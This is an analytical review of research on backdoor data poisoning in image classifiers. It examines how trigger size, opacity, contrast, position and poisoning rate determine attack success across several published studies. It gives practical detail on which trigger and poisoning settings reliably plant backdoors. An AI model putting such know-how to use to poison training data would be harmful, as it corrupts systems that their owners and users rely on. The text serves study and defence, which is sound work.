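# How trigger size, contrast, position and poisoning rate determine whether a backdoor is learned

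## What a backdoor trigger is and how its success is measured

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model give an output someone else chose whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture as a grid of pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. These networks learn from a training set of labelled pictures, so anyone who can alter some of those pictures may be able to plant a backdoor without touching the network's code, a method called data poisoning.

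An attacker takes some photographs of stop signs from a training set of traffic signs, pastes a yellow square the size of a sticky note onto each, changes their labels from "stop" to "speed limit", and mixes them in with the rest. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated that a network trained on this mixture still recognises plain stop signs but reads a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit.

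Training has no separate step for the poisoned pictures. It adjusts the network's weights so as to lower the loss L, a number that grows as the network's predictions f(x) move away from the labels y. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a comparison of trigger properties across four networks and three datasets, write the quantity that training minimises as two sums:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f(x′), y′) over the poisoned examples

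Here x′ is a picture with the trigger on it and y′ is the label paired with it. The network can lower the second sum by outputting the chosen label whenever the trigger is present.

The stop-sign example is dirty-label poisoning because the new labels are false. In clean-label poisoning, every label is true. For example, the attacker adds the yellow square only to pictures of speed-limit signs, and the network may still learn to associate the square with that class. Attacks also differ in how they map classes to outputs. An all-to-one mapping sends triggered inputs of every class to a single target, while an all-to-all mapping assigns each class its own wrong label (a triggered 3 becomes a 4, a triggered 4 becomes a 5).

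### The four basic quantities

N is the number of training examples, k is the number of poisoned ones, and y* is the label the trigger should produce.

- **Attack success rate** = (triggered test inputs for which f(x′) = y*) ÷ (all triggered test inputs)
- **Clean accuracy** = (untriggered test inputs for which f(x) = y) ÷ (all untriggered test inputs)
- **Poison count** = k
- **Poisoning rate** = k ÷ N

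The attack success rate means little without the clean accuracy. A broken network that labels every picture "speed limit" can have a success rate of 100% without having learned a trigger. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a software benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, adds a third measure called robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that still get their original label. Suppose that, among pictures from outside the target class, 40% of the triggered ones get the target label and 15% keep their original label. The other 45% get a different wrong label, so part of the trigger's effect is just to make the pictures harder to classify.

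A network may produce the target label because it has learned the specific trigger or because it reacts to anything odd. To check which, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, also tested their face-recognition networks with a wrong pattern, which should produce the target label in 0% of cases.

Comparisons across datasets need both the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned images, because a rate that sounds negligible can still mean many examples of the same rule. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% (the lowest that Abad and colleagues tried) means 0.005 × 50,000 = 250 poisoned images. Among the roughly 600,000 face photographs that Chen and colleagues worked with, 250 images would be about 0.04%.

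Papers also calculate the poisoning rate with different denominators. Abad and colleagues replaced clean images with poisoned ones, which keeps the size of the training set constant. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the original set, so copies equal to 10% of the original make up 9.1% of the enlarged set. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, uses the ratio of poisoned to clean data, which turns a 10% share into 11.1%. These differences matter little at rates around 0.5%. The discrepancy is larger when a paper reports the share of a single class. For example, 250 images are 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set but 5% of the 5,000 training images in one class.

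### Opacity, contrast and strength

A trigger need not hide what lies beneath it. Chen and colleagues mixed patterns into photographs at a chosen weight, sometimes across the whole picture and sometimes only where an accessory such as a pair of glasses would sit. One formula covers both cases:

x′ = (1 − a·m)x + a·m·t

For each pixel, x is the original value and t is the pattern's value. The mask m is 1 inside the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and the opacity a ranges from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully covering). The formula leaves x unchanged outside the trigger. Inside the trigger, a white patch (t = 255) at opacity 0.3 changes a pixel of value 100 to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 255 = 70 + 76.5 = 146.5.

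Rearranging the formula shows what the trigger does to the pixel:

x′ − x = a·m·(t − x)

The contrast is t − x, the trigger's value minus the pixel value it covers. In the example, the contrast is 155 and the shift is 46.5. The same patch at the same opacity would shift a pixel of value 240 by only 4.5, and wouldn't change a white pixel at all. Opacity alone therefore doesn't determine how visible a trigger is, because it multiplies a contrast that varies from image to image.

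Mathematical models of backdoors usually describe the whole trigger with a single number, its strength. This is the length of the total shift, calculated by squaring the change in every pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. For a square patch s pixels wide on a uniform grey background, the strength is a × |t − x| × s. With the values above, a patch ten pixels wide has a strength of 0.3 × 155 × 10 = 465 in one colour channel. Doubling either the opacity or the width of the patch doubles its strength, but experiments are needed to show whether a real network responds equally to the two changes.

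Published opacity figures need care because several papers report transparency instead, where a higher value usually means a fainter trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), a trigger at 0% transparency is opaque. In *TrojanZoo* (2020), an attack benchmark, a trigger with α = 0.3 is more transparent than one with α = 0. Truong and colleagues (2020) also call their α "transparency" in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, but there a higher α makes the trigger easier to see. An α of 0.3 is therefore an opacity of 0.7 in *TrojanZoo* and 0.3 in *Systematic Evaluation*.

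*STRIP* (2019) lists an attack success rate of 99.93% on CIFAR-10 at 90% transparency, so a faint trigger, at opacity 0.1, worked almost every time. A reader who mistook the 90% for opacity would think the trigger was nearly solid, which would make the high success rate unsurprising.

The trigger at test time can also differ from the one in training. Chen and colleagues trained on glasses at opacity 0.2 and tested with fully opaque ones. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the training and test settings separately across a grid of values. A trigger is matched if its size, opacity and position are the same in training and at test time, and mismatched otherwise.

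### Why "size" misleads

Abad and colleagues give the size of a square patch as a percentage of the picture's width and height. They enlarged CIFAR-10's images from 32 to 128 pixels across, so an 8% patch is about 10 pixels wide and covers 0.64% of the picture's area (0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064). A 4% patch is about 5 pixels wide and covers 0.16%. Doubling the patch size from 4% to 8% therefore quadruples the number of pixels that the trigger changes.

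Other papers measure trigger size differently. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses the ratio of trigger width to image width, which is equivalent to a side percentage. *TrojanZoo* gives dimensions in pixels, such as 3 × 3. Lin and colleagues define size as the number of pixels in the trigger but label their experiments by trigger width, which ranges from 2 to 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 images at their original width of 32 pixels. A ten-pixel square covers nearly 10% of one of those images but only about 0.6% of an enlarged image, a sixteenth as much. Both papers could still accurately describe the trigger as ten pixels wide on CIFAR-10.

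### The floor of the success rate

An attack success rate of 10% can occur even when the network has learned no backdoor. Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes and the experimenter adds the trigger to every picture, including those that already belong to the target class. A network with no backdoor is unaffected by the trigger and labels the target-class pictures correctly. Those pictures are a tenth of the set, so the attack success rate is about 10%.

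As a direct check, Lin and colleagues trained one network on "poisoned" images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the trigger's opacity set to 0, so there was no pattern to learn. The attack's success rate was 9.8% at every test opacity, from invisible to solid.

The floor changes when classes are unequal. The table compares the floor for equal classes with the success rates in Lin and colleagues' experiments when the test trigger was too weak to work.

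| Dataset | Classes | Floor with equal classes | Rate when the trigger fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 10% | about 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 10 | 10% | about 10–11% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 2.3% | mostly under 1% |
| CelebA (faces, grouped by three attributes) | 8 | 12.5% | about 28–30% |

The CelebA figure is what one would expect if more than a quarter of the test pictures belonged to the target class. A CelebA model with a 30% success rate probably has no backdoor, whereas a GTSRB model with the same rate has an unreliable one.

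We can roughly correct for this. Let q be the target class's share of the test set and s the success rate on pictures from all the other classes. If the model still assigns the target-class pictures to the target class, the reported rate is q + (1 − q)s. With ten equal classes, a reported 50% means s = 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. With q at 29%, it means about 30%. The correction shrinks as the reported rate approaches 100%, so it matters most for weak triggers and small poison counts.

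A cleaner remedy is to leave the target class out of the triggered test set, as *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) does. The floor then falls to the rate at which a clean network ordinarily mistakes other classes for the target, which is usually small. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) instead uses the share of triggered pictures that a clean model assigns to the target as a separate baseline. This catches a trigger that happens to look like the target class, since such a trigger would sway even a model that had never trained on it.

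Many one-line definitions of attack success rate don't specify whether to count pictures that already belong to the target class. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) counts triggered inputs "misclassified as the target", which taken literally excludes those pictures, but a reader usually has to check the success rates of failed attacks to find out what a paper did. If those rates cluster near 10% on a ten-class dataset, the target-class pictures were probably included.

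### Training from scratch and retraining the last layers

Experiments also differ in how much of the network the poisoned data can change. Training from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts every layer. Transfer learning starts with a network already trained on another dataset, freezes most of it, and retrains the last layer or the last few.

Chen and colleagues trained one face-recognition network, DeepID, from scratch and retrained only the final layer of a second, pretrained network, VGG-Face. Abad and colleagues used transfer learning. In three of their four networks, they froze everything except the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. In the fourth, AlexNet, they retrained all the classifying layers at the end.

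The difference matters for small triggers. The early layers of an image network respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses. A network trained from scratch on poisoned data can develop early detectors for the trigger itself. A network with frozen early layers has to learn the trigger from the responses those layers already produce, and if a small patch in the corner barely changes them, the last layer has little information for detecting it. The number of poisoned images that is enough in one set-up may therefore be too small in the other, even with the same pictures and the same patch.

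### Two accounts of why networks learn triggers

Researchers explain the learning of triggers in two ways, mostly in passing and without settled names for them.

Under the salience account, a network learns a trigger because the pattern stands out from the ordinary variation in its inputs. Size, opacity and contrast would matter because increasing them makes the pattern stand out more. Abad and colleagues reason this way when they attribute the success of white corner patches on MNIST to the contrast with the black background.

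According to the ease-of-fit account, a network learns a trigger because one simple, consistent rule, "trigger means this label", fits all the poisoned examples and so easily lowers the training loss. The most important factors would then be how reliably the trigger predicts the label and how simple a rule can exploit it. Lin and colleagues come close to this view, remarking that a backdoored model tends to learn the backdoor's features before the normal ones.

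A model might learn a backdoor because the trigger stands out or because it offers a simple rule for predicting the label. A solid white square that always carries the same label does both, so distinguishing these explanations requires triggers that do only one.

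## Experiments that vary size, position, colour and poisoning rate together

An experiment that varies only trigger size measures the effect of size at just one position, colour and poisoning rate. A bigger patch might make the backdoor much easier to learn in the corner of a picture but make little difference in the middle, and an experiment that used only corners would miss this. A factorial design trains a separate network for every combination of settings, so it can reveal interactions, where the effect of one property depends on the value of another.

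In 2023, Abad and colleagues varied all four properties together. They took four networks pretrained on photographs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and retrained them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of 120,000 photographs in 200 classes. The trigger was an opaque square whose sides were 4, 6 or 8% of the picture's width, placed in one of the four corners or in the middle. It was black, white or green, and they chose the green at random to avoid testing only extreme values. The poisoning rate was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2%. Every attack was dirty-label, and they ran each combination five times.

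They give the total as 11,120 backdoored models. The square patches account for most of it:

3 datasets × 4 networks × 4 rates × 3 sizes × 5 positions × 3 colours × 5 repeats = 10,800

Two other attacks, whose triggers cover the whole picture, add 2 attacks × 2 datasets × 4 networks × 4 rates × 5 repeats = 320. The sum matches the reported total only if all three colours were used on MNIST, but Abad and colleagues write that they used green only on the two colour datasets, because MNIST has a single channel. Without green on MNIST, the total would be 9,920. None of the findings depends on which total is right.

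### How size, position and colour interact

Poisoning lowered the networks' accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point in almost every case, so the attack success rates don't come from a general loss of accuracy. The largest drop was ResNet's on TinyImageNet, from 83.96% to 81.90% at a 2% poisoning rate.

The table gives the clearest changes that Abad and colleagues put into numbers.

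| Dataset and network | Held fixed | What changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | black, bottom right, 1% rate | side from 6% to 8% | 40% to over 90% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | black, top right | larger side | about 10% to over 80% |
| MNIST, AlexNet | white, bottom left | side from 4% or 6% to 8% | about 10% to as much as 80% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 4% side, 0.5% rate | black at top right to white at bottom left | 10% to almost 90% |

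Widening the trigger from 6% to 8% of the image width increases its strength by a third and its area by more than three-quarters. With this change, the backdoor in ResNet went from unreliable to dependable.

The effect of position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches worked about equally well in any corner but badly in the middle. Black and white patches under 8% in the middle left every network except AlexNet at around 10%, the score expected without a backdoor when there are ten classes. At 8%, position no longer made a noticeable difference. On TinyImageNet, patches in the middle worked, while those in the corners mostly scored around 0%, close to the 0.5% expected without a backdoor when there are 200 equal classes. Averaging over the three datasets would hide most of the effect of position, even though it determined whether the networks learned a backdoor at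 all.

On MNIST, white patches in the corners worked but black ones failed, because the digits sit on a black background. A black patch there has zero contrast (t − x = 0) and changes nothing, so each "poisoned" picture is an ordinary digit with a false label. In the middle of the image, both colours needed the full 8%, which Abad and colleagues attribute to the patch overlapping the digit. A small white square on a white stroke can also look like part of the stroke.

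The CIFAR-10 results are harder to explain. GoogLeNet's jump from 10% to almost 90% is between black patches in one corner and white patches in another, so position changed along with colour. White also did better than black when both were at the top right, but Abad and colleagues give no figures for that comparison. CIFAR-10's pixels average a little under half of full brightness, so black and white patches are about equally far from a typical background, and trigger strength can't explain the difference.

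The results for green patches are even harder to explain by trigger strength. Small patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 pictures worked on the other three networks only when they were green. On TinyImageNet, green was the most effective colour in the middle, and an 8% green patch was the only kind to reach 40% in a corner. Yet this green (102, 179 and 92 on the red, green and blue channels) is close to the average CIFAR-10 colour of about 125, 123 and 114. Relative to the normal spread of pixel values, a green patch shifts a picture about half as much as a white or black one of the same size.

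That doesn't refute the salience account, but it limits what "standing out" can mean. Photographs contain many small black and white areas, such as shadows, highlights and overcast skies, while a flat square of one particular green may be rarer. If a trigger stands out because it is rare, the length of the pixel shift is a poor measure of salience.

### What a grid cannot explain

A grid experiment can show that the effect of position depends on the dataset, but it can't show why, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10 differ in their subjects, number of classes, how much the experimenters enlarged the images, and the batch size used in training. TinyImageNet's images also come from ImageNet, on which the networks had been pretrained.

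Abad and colleagues suggest that subjects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre, unlike those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. This would help to explain why placing the patch in the middle doesn't weaken the backdoor there, since the patch less often competes with the subject. But it doesn't explain why attack success falls to zero in the corners, because off-centre subjects should make corners only somewhat worse.

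A shortage of poisoned pictures is also an unlikely cause. Each of the 200 equal classes makes up 0.5% of the dataset, so even the lowest poisoning rate supplied about as many triggered pictures as the target class had of its own, and the 2% rate supplied four times as many. If a network still doesn't respond to a corner patch after that many examples, it probably isn't passing information about the patch to the layers being retrained. Pretraining on ImageNet may have made the early layers less sensitive to the borders of these photographs, but no condition in the grid tests this.

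### Whether size matters more than poisoning rate

One of Abad and colleagues' two main conclusions is that trigger size contributes more to success than poisoning rate does. In the plots they base this on, a higher rate greatly increases success for 4% patches but barely changes it for larger ones. This is an interaction between size and rate, so there is no single answer to which matters more. The rate looks unimportant for larger patches because their success was already high and couldn't rise above 100%.

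The comparison between side length and poisoning rate also depends on the ranges tested. Side length doubled across the grid, from 4% to 8%, while the rate quadrupled, from 0.5% to 2%, so there is no common scale for comparing them. A range that started lower would give a different result. On CIFAR-10, the grid's smallest poison count was 250.

Some triggers need far fewer poisoned pictures. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), Truong and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, defined as a share of the target class, for a NasNet network on CIFAR-10. A faint pattern of vertical waves across the whole picture was already extremely effective at 2% of the class, which in their data split is about 60 pictures, or 0.2% of the training set. If the grid had started at 60 pictures instead of 250, the poisoning rate might have looked much more important.

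The frozen layers also bias the comparison in favour of size. A larger patch changes more of the outputs that those layers pass on, while adding more pictures with the same small patch repeats the same weak signal. If the frozen layers discard the patch altogether, adding more pictures won't help the model learn the backdoor.

However, size does seem to matter when no layers are frozen. In *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Delft, Koffas (2021) trained three networks on CIFAR-10, including two small ones from earlier studies, with at most 1.85% of the training data poisoned. The triggers were squares, lines or scattered blocks covering 64, 121, 196 or 289 pixels. The squares were 8 to 17 pixels wide on pictures 32 pixels wide, so even the smallest took up a quarter of the picture's width. The thesis also tested triggers of one to five words in film reviews, and triggers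 in speech recordings. Larger triggers had higher success rates in almost all cases across the three kinds of data. Position mattered only for some networks.

These results agree in direction with the 2023 grid and extend it to much larger patches. They aren't fully independent evidence, since Koffas is also one of the later study's four joint first authors.

A bigger trigger isn't always a better one, as the two whole-image attacks in the grid show. One, SSBA, uses a second neural network to add a faint pattern that differs from picture to picture. The other, WaNet, slightly bends the picture. Both change the entire image, and yet Abad and colleagues found them weaker than a patch:

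| Trigger | Highest success at a 0.5% rate | Highest success at a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| SSBA (faint, different in each picture) | 50% | 90% |
| WaNet (slight bending) | 12% | 59% |
| Opaque square | not stated | 99% |

Both accounts can explain this result. SSBA and WaNet triggers are hard to see, so the salience account predicts that they will be weak. Their patterns are also less uniform, which makes the rule linking them to the label harder for the network to fit. The poisoning rate clearly mattered for both attacks, so the claim about size and rate is limited to opaque squares of 4 to 8%, with 250 or more poisoned pictures, in networks with mostly frozen layers.

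### Why AlexNet resisted

Unlike the other models, AlexNet had a backdoor success rate of nearly 0% when Abad and colleagues retrained only its last layer. To test whether retraining too few parameters was the cause, they unfroze AlexNet's parameters step by step on MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from the output end, and measured success after each step. Success stayed low until they retrained the whole classifier module, the three densely connected layers at the end, and then rose sharply. These tests required more than 1,800 additional models.

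The main grid therefore used an AlexNet with its whole classifier retrained. Even so, it rarely reached high success rates except with patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 pictures, where the other networks did badly. Trigger size affected AlexNet more than any other factor did. With a black patch at the bottom right and a 1% poisoning rate, a 4% side gave at most 20% success, while an 8% side gave a high success rate. The outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which feeds the classifier, changed visibly more for the larger patch. This fits with heat maps of the picture regions behind each prediction, in which the other three networks' attention moved to the trigger when it was present, whereas AlexNet's stayed spread over the whole picture.

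Abad and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that AlexNet is smaller than VGG, so it may have less capacity to store an extra rule. They note that capacity can't fully explain the result, because unfreezing the classifier helps without enlarging the network. The second is dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. AlexNet applies it before its dense layers and VGG after them. Abad and colleagues offer this as a guess that needs more experiments.

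Their set-up suggests a simpler reason. The other three networks kept trainable batch-normalisation layers throughout, so training could amplify an early layer's response to a white square until it reached the output. The standard AlexNet has no batch normalisation, so retraining "only the last layer" froze everything below its output. One could easily test this by freezing batch normalisation in the other three networks and checking whether their success rates fall to AlexNet's level.

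The description of AlexNet's training is also inconsistent. In some passages the convolutional layers stay frozen in the main grid, and in others some are unfrozen. On TinyImageNet, unfreezing some of these layers lowered clean accuracy from about 46% to 21.73%, and Abad and colleagues used the partly unfrozen version. AlexNet's results on TinyImageNet therefore come from a network that had largely failed at its ordinary task.

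The unfreezing experiment shows that making more layers trainable made the backdoor easier to plant in one network. Abad and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch. *TrojanZoo* directly compares training from scratch with retraining an existing network, with no layers frozen in either case. For a plain patch, the success rate was 76.9% from scratch and 72.4% with retraining. This small gap suggests that freezing layers matters much more than starting from a pretrained network.

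### Why TrojanZoo found that size hardly matters

*TrojanZoo* compared eight attacks in one software framework and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. On CIFAR-10, widening the trigger from 2 to 5 pixels raised the success rate of most attacks by less than 10 percentage points. Opacity had a much stronger effect. With a trigger 3 pixels wide, the success rate of most attacks fell sharply once opacity dropped below 0.4. Two attacks, LB and IMC, seemed insensitive to opacity. LB works on the network's internal representations instead of its final predictions, and IMC optimises the trigger and the network together.

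Even one-pixel triggers often succeeded more than 95% of the time at full opacity on CIFAR-10. At 0.7 opacity on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, every attack with a one-pixel trigger had a success rate of about 10%, the floor. Opacity may not explain the whole difference, because the datasets also differ, and one pixel is a far smaller part of a photograph 224 pixels wide than of one 32 pixels wide.

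A fairer comparison in an appendix undercuts the claim about size. *TrojanZoo* left one-pixel triggers out of the size plot because they also failed on CIFAR-10 at opacity 0.2, the opacity used in that experiment. The measured range of 2 to 5 pixels therefore began just above a threshold. If the plot had included one-pixel triggers, it would have shown success jumping from its lowest level to a usable one when the trigger grew by one pixel in width and height.

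The ranges also differed in how much they changed trigger strength, which rises 2.5-fold from 2 to 5 pixels but 5-fold from opacity 0.2 to 1. In separate experiments, success for a plain patch 3 pixels wide was 72.4% at opacity 0.2 and 94.5% at full opacity, a gain of about 9.5 points per doubling of strength. If the plain patch was among the "most attacks" that gained less than 10 points from the extra width, its gain from size was under 7.6 points per doubling. On that assumption, size matters somewhat less than opacity, but the difference is much smaller than the two plots suggest.

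To put the results on one scale, we can use a rough index of a square patch's relative strength: opacity × patch width ÷ picture width. This is the patch's trigger strength, leaving out contrast, which is unknown, divided by the picture's width. Dividing by width makes sense because the ordinary variation in a picture, measured as a length in the same way, also grows with the picture's width.

| Pictures | Trigger width | Opacity | Relative strength | Attack success rate |
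|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 224 pixels wide | 1 pixel | 0.7 | 0.3% | about 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | 1 pixel | 0.2 | 0.6% | failed |
| ImageNet | 7 pixels | 0.2 | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet | 3 pixels | 1 | 1.3% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 pixels | 0.2 | 1.9% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 pixel | 1 | 3.1% | often over 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 pixels | 1 | 9.4% | 94.5% |

The one-pixel rows are for several attacks, and the others are for the plain patch. Every trigger with a relative strength below 1% failed, and every trigger above 1% worked. A 7-pixel patch on ImageNet failed while a 3-pixel patch worked, because the wider patch was five times fainter.

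Seven results from different experiments can't establish a law, and the index doesn't rank the successful triggers. On a dataset of faces, an opaque patch 25 pixels wide (relative strength 11%) succeeded 85.6% of the time, less often than the 3-pixel patch on ImageNet. Arrangement also matters independently of strength. When *TrojanZoo* scattered nine trigger pixels at random instead of packing them into a 3 × 3 square, the plain attack's success rate rose from 72.4% to 97.6%. The plain attack doesn't optimise its trigger, so the paper's explanation, that scattering leaves more room for optimisation, can't apply to it. Perhaps scattered pixels reach more of the small windows through which a convolutional network scans a picture.

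The index does show that differences in size and opacity don't explain why the two studies disagree. Abad and colleagues tested only opaque patches, so the relative strengths ran from 4% to 8%. Many of these patches failed, even though patches in *TrojanZoo* began to work at a much lower strength. The poisoning rate doesn't explain the disagreement either, since the plain attack in *TrojanZoo* used 1%, which is in the middle of the grid's range.

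The difference in training probably explains this. In *TrojanZoo*, the attacker retrains the network, including the early layers, so those layers can learn to respond to a tiny patch. The attacker also controls how the data reach the network. By default, each training batch contained poisoned pictures together with their clean originals, so the trigger was the only difference between two pictures with different labels. When *TrojanZoo* instead mixed the poisoned pictures into the dataset at random, as happens in ordinary data poisoning, the plain attack's success rate fell from 72.4% to 59.3%. The trigger was the same, but training isolated it less cleanly, which modestly supports the ease-of-fit account.

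*TrojanZoo* also adjusted the length of training so that no attack lost more than 3 points of clean accuracy. A weak trigger could therefore get more training than a strong one, which would further reduce the measured effect of size. Neither study crossed patch size and opacity with the number of retrained layers, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from freezing layers.

### How the network and the pattern change the result

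Truong and colleagues varied the type of pattern instead of the size of a patch. They fine-tuned three pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and on Flowers, a set of 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower. Their triggers included an opaque black square 22 pixels wide, the wave pattern at opacity 0.1, and, at opacity 0.5, a "low-variance" pattern built from the directions in which the dataset's pictures differ least. Poisoned pictures replaced 10% of the target class, or about 2% of the training set for Flowers and 1% for CIFAR-10. They used each class as the target in turn and averaged the results.

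| Trigger | Flowers: ResNet-50 | Flowers: NasNet | Flowers: NasNet-Mobile | CIFAR-10: ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10: NasNet | CIFAR-10: NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square | 75% | 65% | 33% | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| Waves | 24% | 18% | 14% | 90% | 63% | 79% |
| Low-variance | 26% | 6% | 12% | 55% | 6% | 16% |

On ResNet-50, the waves did 16 points better than the square on CIFAR-10 and 51 points worse on Flowers. These effects differ by 67 points, which is the size of the interaction between pattern and dataset. On NasNet, the square did better on both datasets, so the network also matters.

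The two triggers are also close in relative strength on Flowers. The square covers 9.8% of the image width (22 of 224 pixels) at full opacity, and the waves cover 100% of the width at opacity 0.1. With contrast left out, both come to about 10%, but one succeeded three times as often as the other. Relative strength may help find the point below which a patch disappears, but it is a poor guide to which of two visible patterns a network will learn more readily.

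The low-variance trigger reached 6% success on NasNet on both datasets. Truong and colleagues had set its opacity to the highest level before the change became completely apparent to a person. The trigger changes pictures in directions where they ordinarily vary very little, so if salience means standing out statistically, it should have been easy to learn. But a pattern can have unusual pixel values and still be faint, and they didn't match the triggers for strength. When they raised the opacity of the waves and the low-variance pattern in a further 432 runs, success could rise significantly, and the best results came at levels plainly visible to people.

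Comparisons between networks are even less settled. Abad and colleagues found VGG the easiest to backdoor and argue that bigger networks can encode more patterns from a few examples. *TrojanZoo* ranks ResNet as the most vulnerable, followed by DenseNet and then VGG, and attributes the order to connections that carry trigger signals forward more effectively. The two studies used different versions (VGG-19 and ResNet-152 in the grid, VGG-13 and ResNet-18 in *TrojanZoo*) and left different layers free to train. In the results of Truong and colleagues, the small NasNet-Mobile resisted best on Flowers, which fits the capacity argument, but on CIFAR-10 it learned the waves more often than the full-sized NasNet did. Capacity alone therefore doesn't predict vulnerability across these experiments. Training settings also differ between networks. On TinyImageNet, for example, the grid trained VGG with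 a different optimiser because the usual one left its clean accuracy at about 37%.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) extends size and position tests from classifiers to vision-language models, which take a picture and write text about it. The test uses an attack called VLOOD, which trains on data unlike the model's original training data and adds its own loss function. The results therefore reflect that training method as well as the trigger, and aren't directly comparable with those from experiments that vary the trigger using ordinary data poisoning.

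Truong and colleagues ran two further experiments that changed neither the trigger nor the number of poisoned pictures. One compared taking all the poisoned pictures from a single class with taking them from every class except the target. On CIFAR-10 with the wave trigger, using many classes raised the attack's success rate from 58% to 97% on ResNet-50 and from 27% to 73% on NasNet. When every poisoned picture shows, say, a cat, a network can fit them with the rule "waves on a cat mean truck", which may not carry over to other classes. When the pictures come from many classes, "waves mean truck" is the simpler rule.

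The other experiment added penalties to the training loss, using ResNet-50, Flowers and the black square, with 50 models for each penalty. One penalty, the soft nearest neighbours loss, depends on which pictures lie close together in the network's last hidden layer. It cut average success from 82% to 51% with only a marginal loss of clean accuracy, though results varied widely between runs. Two other penalties lowered success by less, and a fourth, which blends the internal representations of pairs of pictures, did not lower the average. The square was equally conspicuous throughout, so its visibility can't explain the 31-point drop. The penalty changed how hard the poisoned pictures were to fit, which is consistent with the ease-of-fit account, but it also changed how the network represented every other picture, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

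## Experiments that vary opacity, size and pattern separately in training and testing

An attack can fail because the network never learned the trigger, or because it learned the trigger but responds only to a stronger version. When the training and test triggers match, both failures produce the same low success rate.

Lin and colleagues distinguished them by setting the training and testing triggers independently. For each kind of trigger, they varied a property such as opacity or width, which they call "intensity", and chose several values from faint to strong, usually nine. They trained a separate model on data poisoned at each intensity and tested every model at every intensity. With nine intensities, this gives 81 success rates per trigger and dataset.

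The experiments cover seven attacks in 13 versions. One attack pastes a patch onto the image, either a square of varying opacity or a small picture of a bomb, a flower or a Pokémon character in varying widths. Another faintly blends a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise into the whole image. The other five add stripes, bend the image, compress it, reduce its colours or apply a photo filter.

The poisoning rate was 5% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 10% on CelebA. On CIFAR-10 that means 2,500 poisoned pictures, ten times the smallest count in Abad and colleagues' grid. The network was ResNet-18, except on MNIST, where a small convolutional network was enough. Lin and colleagues have released the code and data, so other researchers can reproduce the grids.

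### How to read the grid

The table shows part of the grid for a square patch on CIFAR-10. Each row is one model, with the faintest training trigger at the top, and each column is a test opacity. The entries are attack success rates in per cent.

| Training opacity | Test 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
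| 0.3 | 89.0 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.4 | 64.8 | 95.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.6 | 11.1 | 43.4 | 91.3 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.8 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 53.8 | 91.9 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.0 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

Lin and colleagues divide the grid into four regions:

- **Not learned** (they write "not converged"): the top row, where success stays low even with an opaque test trigger.
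- **Matched**: the diagonal.
- **Generalising**: the area to the right of the diagonal, where the test trigger is stronger than the training trigger and the attack still works.
- **Overfitted**: the lower left, where the test trigger is much weaker than the training trigger and success falls back to the floor.

An experiment that uses the same trigger in training and testing measures only the diagonal, so it would include the failure in the top left corner but not the one in the bottom left.

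### The opacity threshold

Along the diagonal, success jumps from 13.3% at opacity 0.2 to 98.7% at 0.3. The lower figure is close to the 10% floor.

The network can detect the patch at opacity 0.2, since the model trained at 0.3 gave the target label to 89.0% of pictures with a 0.2 trigger. But the model trained on 2,500 examples of the 0.2 patch didn't learn to use it. The same thing happened on MNIST, where a model trained at opacity 0.15 scored 62.6% on triggers at 0.1, while a model trained at 0.1 scored 10.1% on them.

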